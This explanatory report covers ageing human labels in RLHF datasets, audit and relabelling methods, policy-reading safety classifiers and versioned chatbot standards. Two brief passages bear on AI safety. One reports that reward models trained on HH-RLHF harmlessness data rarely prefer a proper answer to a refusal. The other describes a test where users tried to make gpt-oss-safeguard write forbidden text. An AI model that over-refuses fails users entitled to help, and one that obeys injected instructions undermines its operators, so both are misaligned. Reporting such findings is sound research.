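Newer datasets fix several weaknesses of HH-RLHF. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses *HelpSteer2* and *MultiPref* for training. Both have several human judgements for each comparison, so researchers can see where people disagree. HH-Golden keeps the HH-RLHF prompts but replaces the preferred responses with higher-quality ones generated by a model, as *PLC-DPO* explains.

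In other datasets, language models do much of the labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process where people label some comparisons and language models label others after seeing similar human-labelled examples. Anthropic made a related change in *Constitutional AI* (2022), training its assistant with human labels for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness. These methods can supply many new labels cheaply but, as with machine-written tests, those labels may reflect an older standard.

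The tests for reward models have changed too. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, with sections on chat, reasoning and safety. Some models now score above 95%. According to Tanwar and Atanasova, RewardBench 2, released in 2025, has harder comparisons and requires the model to pick the best of several responses. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four responses, compared with 50% with two.

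A harder benchmark can still score answers by an old standard. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) notes that existing reward-model benchmarks cover moral judgement only sparsely. So although RewardBench 2 made strong models easier to tell apart, it didn't replace old moral judgements with current ones. The new preference datasets didn't either, because none of them includes new labels for the 2022 comparisons from a similar group of people.

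### What current audits can detect

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions reward models favour. The main test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 social groups. Elle had each of seven models score every possible answer, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with the groups' answers. Ranking the groups by how closely they matched each model gave similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with Southerners and people with less formal education.

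Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, agreement with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this spread may come from the size of the rewards. If people divide 50%, 30% and 20% among three ordered answers, a model with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 scores 0.92 on Elle's measure for such answers, while one with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 scores 0.72, although both rank the answers identically.

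Elle compared groups rather than years, so the study can't detect norm drift. Polling firms often repeat a question for decades, so a researcher could adapt the method to check whether a reward model's ranking of the answers is closer to public opinion in 2015 or in 2025. This would date the ranking, but it wouldn't show whether it came from the preference labels or from the underlying language model.

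A reward model's scores depend a good deal on the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as a response to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The difference was medium-sized, at about two fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

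The same split appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models before anyone trained them on preferences. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on both, with identical data and settings, and report that the difference was surprisingly durable. A team that relabels its data and changes its base model at once therefore can't tell which change altered the reward model's values. The study has no dated human judgements, so it can't detect norm drift, but it shows that the effect of changing the base model can be mistaken for it.

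Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models on existing datasets about bias, safety and ethics, and examined five closely. Those five chose the action that followed a social norm in 88% to 95% of pairs from *Moral Stories*, but matched the answer key in only 70% to 75% of pairs from ETHICS. Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the tests that have an answer key and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes.

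Their study can't detect norm drift because it takes the old answer keys as correct, but it does show how easily a change of format could look like a moral change. On properly matched pairs from the commonsense part of ETHICS, one model's accuracy rose from 39% to almost 100% when the prompt included an instruction. Two audits several years apart can therefore be compared only if they use exactly the same wording.

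In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that labellers who spend long periods reading distressing material start to prefer more comforting responses. If a fifth of labels came from people in this state and their preferences shifted by 15 percentage points, the average preference would shift by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 labellers working in groups of 200 provide as much evidence as about 48 independent labellers.

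They propose using timestamps to look for drift within a work session and over the calendar, while controlling for the topic, the model version and the instructions. They have a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet. Of these audits, theirs comes closest to detecting norm drift, because it would show a lasting change in labels. But such a change could also come from years of worse working conditions, and only fresh judgements of the same items would help separate the two causes. Nobody could run the timestamp analysis on the public HH-RLHF files.

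### A relabelling audit

The nearest published suggestions are brief. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) recommends having human experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of a dataset to estimate its error rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies for "annotator drift". The procedure below combines these suggestions with the retest studies and audits above, and is not an established protocol.

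1. Group the old comparisons by topic and date, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Recruit people similar to the original labellers. Randomly give some of them the old instructions and the rest the new ones.
3. Measure retest disagreement by repeating some comparisons after about two weeks.
4. Score the sampled comparisons with the reward model, and see whether it agrees more often with the old labels or the new ones.
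5. Retrain only on topics where the difference is larger than ordinary disagreement can explain.

An auditor of HH-RLHF could start with the ten topics, including theft, privacy, drugs and racist language, that Chehbouni and colleagues found among its harmlessness prompts. Because the comparisons have no dates, the auditor would have to treat them all as belonging to one period ending in April 2022.

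Using both sets of instructions helps avoid mistaking an effect of the question for a change in norms. Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models on only the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and tested them on questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The models preferred the proper answer to a refusal only 6% of the time. The workers who labelled the data had to pick the more harmful response, and a bare refusal is hardly ever that, so the result doesn't show that people in 2022 wanted chatbots to refuse far more often than people do now. Bai and colleagues noticed the problem and planned to ask for the best response in future. If people today still favour refusals when asked the old question, the question is responsible and norms needn't have changed.

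When labels change under the old instructions, the auditor should show some of those comparisons to another group of annotators, with a note giving the 2022 meaning of any words whose meaning has since changed. If this group gives the old labels, language drift caused the change.

### Correcting for ordinary disagreement

Suppose each label has two possible values and random errors are equally likely in both directions. Then:

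share truly changed = (observed flips − retest rate) / (1 − 2 × retest rate)

If the right answer to an item hasn't changed, its two labels differ at the retest rate. If it has changed, the labels differ unless an error hides the change, which happens at the same rate. Adding the flips from both groups gives the observed share of flips, and solving for the share of items whose right answer changed gives the formula.

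If 14% of labels flip over several years and 8% flip in a short retest, the share that really changed is 0.06 / 0.84, or about 7%. A sample of 500 items would then have 70 flips. About 36 items would have really changed, and 33 of those would show up as flips. The other 37 flips would be errors. The formula gives only the total, so the auditor still doesn't know which flips are real.

With 500 items for the long comparison and a separate 500 for the retest, the 95% interval around 7% runs from about 3% to 11.5%. The estimate would fall to 5% if the true retest rate were 10%, and rise to 9% if it were 6%.

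The formula also assumes that errors are as common now as in 2022, that errors at the two dates are unrelated, and that changed items are no harder to judge than others. The last assumption is doubtful, because opinion probably changes most on questions that people already find difficult. If the retest rate is 30% on the changed items and 8% on average, the same 14% flip rate means that about 15% of items have changed, twice the original estimate.

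An auditor of HH-RLHF would have to recruit new people, so the baseline should be how often two comparable people disagree today, which is higher than the retest rate. If that baseline is 30% and 34% of the new labels differ from those collected in 2022, the formula gives 10%. The interval runs from −3% to 23%, so a sample of 500 would be almost useless to the auditor.

A majority vote of five new people reduces errors in the new labels, but each old label still comes from one person. If everyone has the same error rate on every item, one old label and a new majority would differ on about 21% of unchanged items. The auditor can measure this baseline by comparing one person's answer today with the majority of five others. Matching the precision of the first example would then take about 1,900 items, or more if a few people did most of the labelling.

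### Deciding whether to retrain

The reward model's scores provide a second check. In the example with 70 flips among 500 items, the scores match either the old label or the new one on each flipped item. If all the flips came from random errors that were equally common at both dates, the scores should match each set of labels about 35 times. If they match the old label 45 times and the new one 25 times, the model's accuracy is four points higher on the old labels. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the model has probably learned a standard that has since changed.

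This check works only on comparisons that the model didn't see in training, since it may have memorised errors in the others. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 161,000 training comparisons and 8,550 test comparisons in the HH-RLHF release. About 27% of the dataset concerns harmlessness, so roughly 2,300 test items are suitable. That is enough for one overall audit, but an auditor who wanted 1,900 items on each of ten topics would have to hold back training data and retrain the reward model.

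Testing ten topics also raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing had changed and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40%. The developer should confirm any apparent change on a fresh sample from the same topic before paying for retraining.

The 500 audited items are too few to teach a reward model a new standard, so the developer has to collect more labels on that topic and remove the old ones or give them less weight, as with age weighting. The new reward model should start from the same base model as the old one. If its scores also change on topics that were stable in the audit, the retraining has had an unintended effect.

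### Cost and labellers who use AI

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. A conversation in HH-RLHF had about four comparisons, so at that rate each comparison cost roughly 38 to 48 cents. An audit of 1,900 comparisons needs 11 judgements on each: five under the old instructions, five under the new ones and one more for the baseline. At 50 cents a judgement, the audit would cost about $10,000.

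Having five people relabel all 42,000 harmlessness comparisons would cost about $105,000, the same as auditing ten topics at full precision. For a dataset this small, it makes sense to audit the dataset as a whole first and then relabel the topics that look worst. Company datasets may be far larger, which makes sampling more worthwhile. The labellers also have to read a good deal of abusive material.

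New labellers may also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. If the chatbot learned from older labels, the audit would compare the old standard with itself. Few of the HH-RLHF workers could have used a chatbot this way, because they finished before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That is a reason to preserve their labels as a historical record.

If three in ten new labels came from a chatbot that still followed the old norm, the audit would find only 5% of items changed in the example where 7% had. It might also look more reliable than an audit done without chatbots, because people who consult the same chatbot agree with each other and give the same answer two weeks later. A stronger language model could also follow the old norm, so it can't replace people here, although it may be good enough for finding careless errors.

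The instructions can ban chatbots, but the ban is hard to enforce. The auditor could check whether some labellers match a popular chatbot's answers much more often than others, though a person may honestly agree with it. A better safeguard is to have a random subset of labellers work under supervision, without access to a chatbot. If they depart from the 2022 labels more often than the rest, the auditor should rely on the supervised answers and collect more labels in the same way.

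## gpt-oss-safeguard: classifiers that read a written policy

An auditor who finds stale labels in HH-RLHF has to pay people for new ones, and the developer then has to retrain the reward model. With a safety classifier that reads a written policy, the developer only has to edit the policy.

### A policy and a post

OpenAI released two such classifiers in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could supply one on fake reviews. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that passes the policy to the model as its standing instructions and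 has it end each reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

To train an ordinary safety classifier, people apply a policy to thousands of examples. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples they flagged from the rest, but it isn't given the policy itself. If the gaming forum bans all talk of cheating and later permits it for single-player games, someone has to find the old posts about those games, relabel them and retrain the classifier, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard the forum adds a sentence to its policy.

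Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, was an earlier version of this idea. Its prompt contained a list of harm categories, which developers could replace with their own. To make the model rely on the list, Meta deleted categories from some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe" if the text violated only deleted categories. Llama Guard gave only a verdict and the category violated, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first.

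The training still uses human labels. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. The aim was to teach it how to apply a policy, whatever the policy forbids. OpenAI doesn't give dates for the experts' judgements.

### Accuracy and cost

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on an internal test and two public ones. The public tests are a moderation dataset from 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of questions that users asked a chatbot.

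| Model | Right on every policy | F1 on the 2022 set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the classifier training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

In the internal test, the model judges each text under several policies at once and gets credit only if every verdict is right. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there are. If errors were independent, the 46.3% score would correspond to 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. A developer therefore can't tell from this score how reliably the model applies a single policy.

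OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every item is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

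The written reasoning helps a developer find mistakes, but it can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy. People could also put instructions to the classifier in the posts it judges. In one test, the model had standing instructions not to write "access granted", and a user tried to make it do so. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the models OpenAI built them from. That test used ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how often instructions hidden in posts would work on a classifier.

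### The moderation endpoint

OpenAI's free moderation service takes the older approach, scoring text and images in 13 categories that OpenAI has defined. Hateful remarks about chess players, for instance, count as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group. A developer who disagrees can decide what to do with the scores but can't change the definition. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns developers that rules based on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

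The service has better version records than Perspective had. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced omni-moderation-latest on September 26, 2024. The model also has a fixed name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still presented it as the service's model in June 2026, 20 months later. The omni-moderation-latest alias had apparently pointed to the same model throughout.

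The 2026 document reports tests only on data available at the 2024 release, including two hate and toxicity datasets from 2018, so it doesn't show how well the model handles newer language. It describes expert labelling as part of training but gives no dates for it.

Model names can also mislead. OpenAI's *text-moderation* lists two aliases for the previous generation, one ending in "latest" and one in "stable", that point to the same deprecated model. *Choose the latest Moderation model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, warns that requests without a model name went to that old model. The old model did not flag "Which artist could help with a murder?", which the poster thought it should have. The service's replies included the model's name, so users could store the version with each verdict.

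### Dated standards for chatbots

Developers also write standards for the chatbots themselves, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both are public, and anyone may reuse them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the Spec's recent changes.

| Date | Document | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Constitution | First version |
| 2024 | Model Spec | First version |
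| February 12, 2025 | Model Spec | Second release, now in the public domain |
| September 12, 2025 | Model Spec | Rules for AI agents, new levels of authority, revisions based on public input |
| October 27, 2025 | Model Spec | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant |
| December 18, 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for users under 18 |
| January 21, 2026 | Constitution | New version with more emphasis on principles |
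| August 18, 2026 | Model Spec | Clearer guidance on teenagers and false premises, removal of outdated instructions |

OpenAI keeps the source text of its Model Spec in a public repository, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. The repository archives every release except the first, from 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* warned that not every update would get a blog post, so researchers have to check the archive.

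Most of the documented reasons for these revisions concern the models or products rather than public morality. The August 2026 update removed guidance for models that could not yet reason before answering. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an earlier example of such guidance, an instruction to show the work on hard calculations, which newer models learn to do without being told. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its constitution partly because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations.

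Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the new constitution moves away from a simple list, although it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. General principles probably need fewer revisions than specific rules. A list of forbidden words is out of date as soon as people invent a new insult, while a principle against demeaning people would cover it. But applying that principle depends on the model's judgment of what counts as demeaning, and no change record will show when that judgment is out of date.

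### From a written standard to labels and grades

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training text and to rank responses. To rank responses this way, a model usually reads the written standard and two responses, and its choice becomes the preference label. When the standard changes, the developer can have the model rank the same responses again in a few hours without hiring anyone.

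The chatbot or reward model trained on those labels doesn't change until the developer retrains it. OpenAI says training may lag behind the Spec, which usually describes the behaviour the company wants up to three months ahead. Editing the text therefore has an immediate effect only on a model that receives the text when it judges, as gpt-oss-safeguard does.

OpenAI also uses the Spec to grade finished chatbots. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance, then graded each answer from 1 to 7. It graded each answer five times, and the answer passed if the median grade was 6 or 7. To check the notes, people labelled sample answers as compliant or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts reached using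 the notes.

GPT-4o, from 2024, complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe note that some improvement is expected because the Spec has changed since the older models were trained, but they don't estimate how much. They could regrade GPT-4o's answers under the February 2025 text, with compliance notes rewritten to match. If GPT-4o then complied on 78%, newer rules would explain 6 points of the 17-point gap. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers, which may have raised its score, the highest of the six models.

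Outsiders have little time left to repeat the test with the same grader, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in its developer service on December 11, 2026. To reproduce old grades, a researcher needs both the archived standard and the model that interpreted it.

*SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' published standards and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers report results for every behaviour in their standards, at release and afterwards. Those reports would be more useful for studying change if developers listed the version of the standard and the grader with each result.

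### A revision based on public input

In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

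OpenAI looked for better wording for the Spec in two ways. In the first, a model proposed changes, ranked the responses again under the new text, and kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read people's explanations and proposed changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

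The release notes for September 12, 2025 credit this process with several improvements, apparently including clearer wording about when a chatbot should keep its instructions confidential. The next version, OpenAI (2025), tells the assistant to offer support when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. Its example is a user who lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. This guidance is close to what the researcher had inferred, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the survey led to it.

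The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show norm drift. Some proposals clarified the loose wording of a principle people already agreed with, and others would have changed the principle itself. Either kind of disagreement could have existed for years. However, OpenAI has published the rankings, so researchers could give the same prompts to a comparable group in 2030 and see which preferences had changed. It would also be worth showing people the revised text, since OpenAI never asked the participants whether they approved of the final wording.

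### Testing a revised clause on 400 posts

Suppose a company's policy contains the clause "Flag content that is demeaning to people with a disability." After complaints, the company adds a sentence: "This includes using a disability as an insult for someone who does not have it." To test the effect of the new sentence, the company collects a fixed set of 400 posts that mention disabilities or use words for them.

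The company first runs the model twice with the old text and finds that 6 verdicts differ, which shows how much the model varies when the text stays the same. It then runs the model with the new text, and 60 verdicts differ from the first run. Five people judge each of those 60 posts by their own standards, without seeing either text.

| Change in verdict | Posts | People would flag | People would allow |
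|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed before, flagged now | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| Flagged before, allowed now | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The new text matches people's judgments on 39 of the 60 posts and the old one on 21, a gain of 18 posts, or 4.5 percentage points across the whole set.

The 16 posts that people would allow include jokes such as "the referee must be blind". To find out what went wrong, the company asks trained reviewers to apply the new clause to all 16. If the reviewers also flag 12 of them, the clause is too broad for those posts and needs an exception. The model would then have misread the clause on the other 4, so the company should add examples or try a different model. Fresh labels from people who never saw the policy don't show which of these two faults caused an error.

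The company also needs labels for some of the 340 posts whose verdicts stayed the same. If people disagree with the classifier on 9 of a random sample of 60, they would probably disagree with it on about 51 of the 340, though the true number could be anywhere from 28 to 89. The revised classifier would then disagree with people on about 72 posts in all, and checking only the changed verdicts would miss most of them.

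If the company now adds an exception for jokes about referees, it should test the revised policy on new posts, because it wrote the exception to fit the old ones. It also can't conclude that norms have changed without comparable labels from earlier years. People in 2020 may already have objected to the 36 posts, in which case the clause was badly worded from the start.

### Does an editable policy solve ageing?

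gpt-oss-safeguard saves developers the considerable work of relabeling a training set whenever a rule changes. But the model's earlier training affects how it interprets the policy. OpenAI acknowledges this about the model that ranked responses for its survey, whose training on human preferences "likely influences its interpretation of expected behavior". Two classifiers given the same policy could therefore disagree about what counts as "demeaning", much as reward models inherit different values from their base models.

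A company that notices "gammon" turning into an insult can add a definition and examples to the policy the same day, and the model can apply them even if the new sense wasn't in its training data. This works well for changes that somebody notices, but less well for a gradual shift in a general word like "demeaning", because any definition will use other words, such as "contempt", that the model also learned from old text. The company would still need fresh human labels to discover the shift.

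Old test labels also remain a problem, because a score of 82.9% against labels from 2022 is weak evidence of whether people today would agree with the verdicts. For that 2022 moderation set, OpenAI used its internal policies but adapted one to account for later changes. This is a sensible way to check whether a model follows a text, since old labels should be paired with the rule people used to make them. An ordinary classifier can't switch between rules like this.

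Version records also matter more when policies are easy to edit. A developer supplies the policy as text in a request, and nothing forces them to number it. OpenAI often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. If it loosened a policy after a month, the share of flagged content would fall even if users behaved as before, and a researcher without the policy's history could mistake this for an improvement in behaviour.

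OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for reusable prompts stored on its service, and told developers to move the text into their application code. That may help with versioning, since programmers normally track changes to code. Developers should also log the policy and model versions with every verdict, which would meet the version requirement that Hartmann and colleagues set for Perspective's successors. A developer who has downloaded a model's weights, such as gpt-oss-safeguard's, can run an old policy on the same model years later.

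Finally, a written policy stays the same until someone with authority edits it, so someone has to decide that a norm has changed. Labels collected every year would shift with labellers' views, even if nobody at the company had noticed. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve it. OpenAI says it usually updates the Spec in response to feedback, problems found internally, changes in safety policy, and new products. A slow change in norms that produces no complaints could happen without any of these prompting an update.

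Publication alone doesn't give the public a say, either. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, criticises Anthropic's apparent assumption that people wouldn't want to study the details of Claude's constitution. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he argues that if the company thought the text was too hard for the public, it should have written a version better suited to them.

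OpenAI replies to such worries that intelligence alone can't settle questions of value, so people need explicit rules they can debate, and that publishing the rules makes any change to them public. This is a good argument for written policies over hidden labelling instructions, which someone at a company also has to write, but it applies only to what a company publishes. The public Spec may leave out details, and a platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can keep its whole policy private. Users would then see which posts disappeared, but not which sentence of the policy had changed or who had decided to change it.
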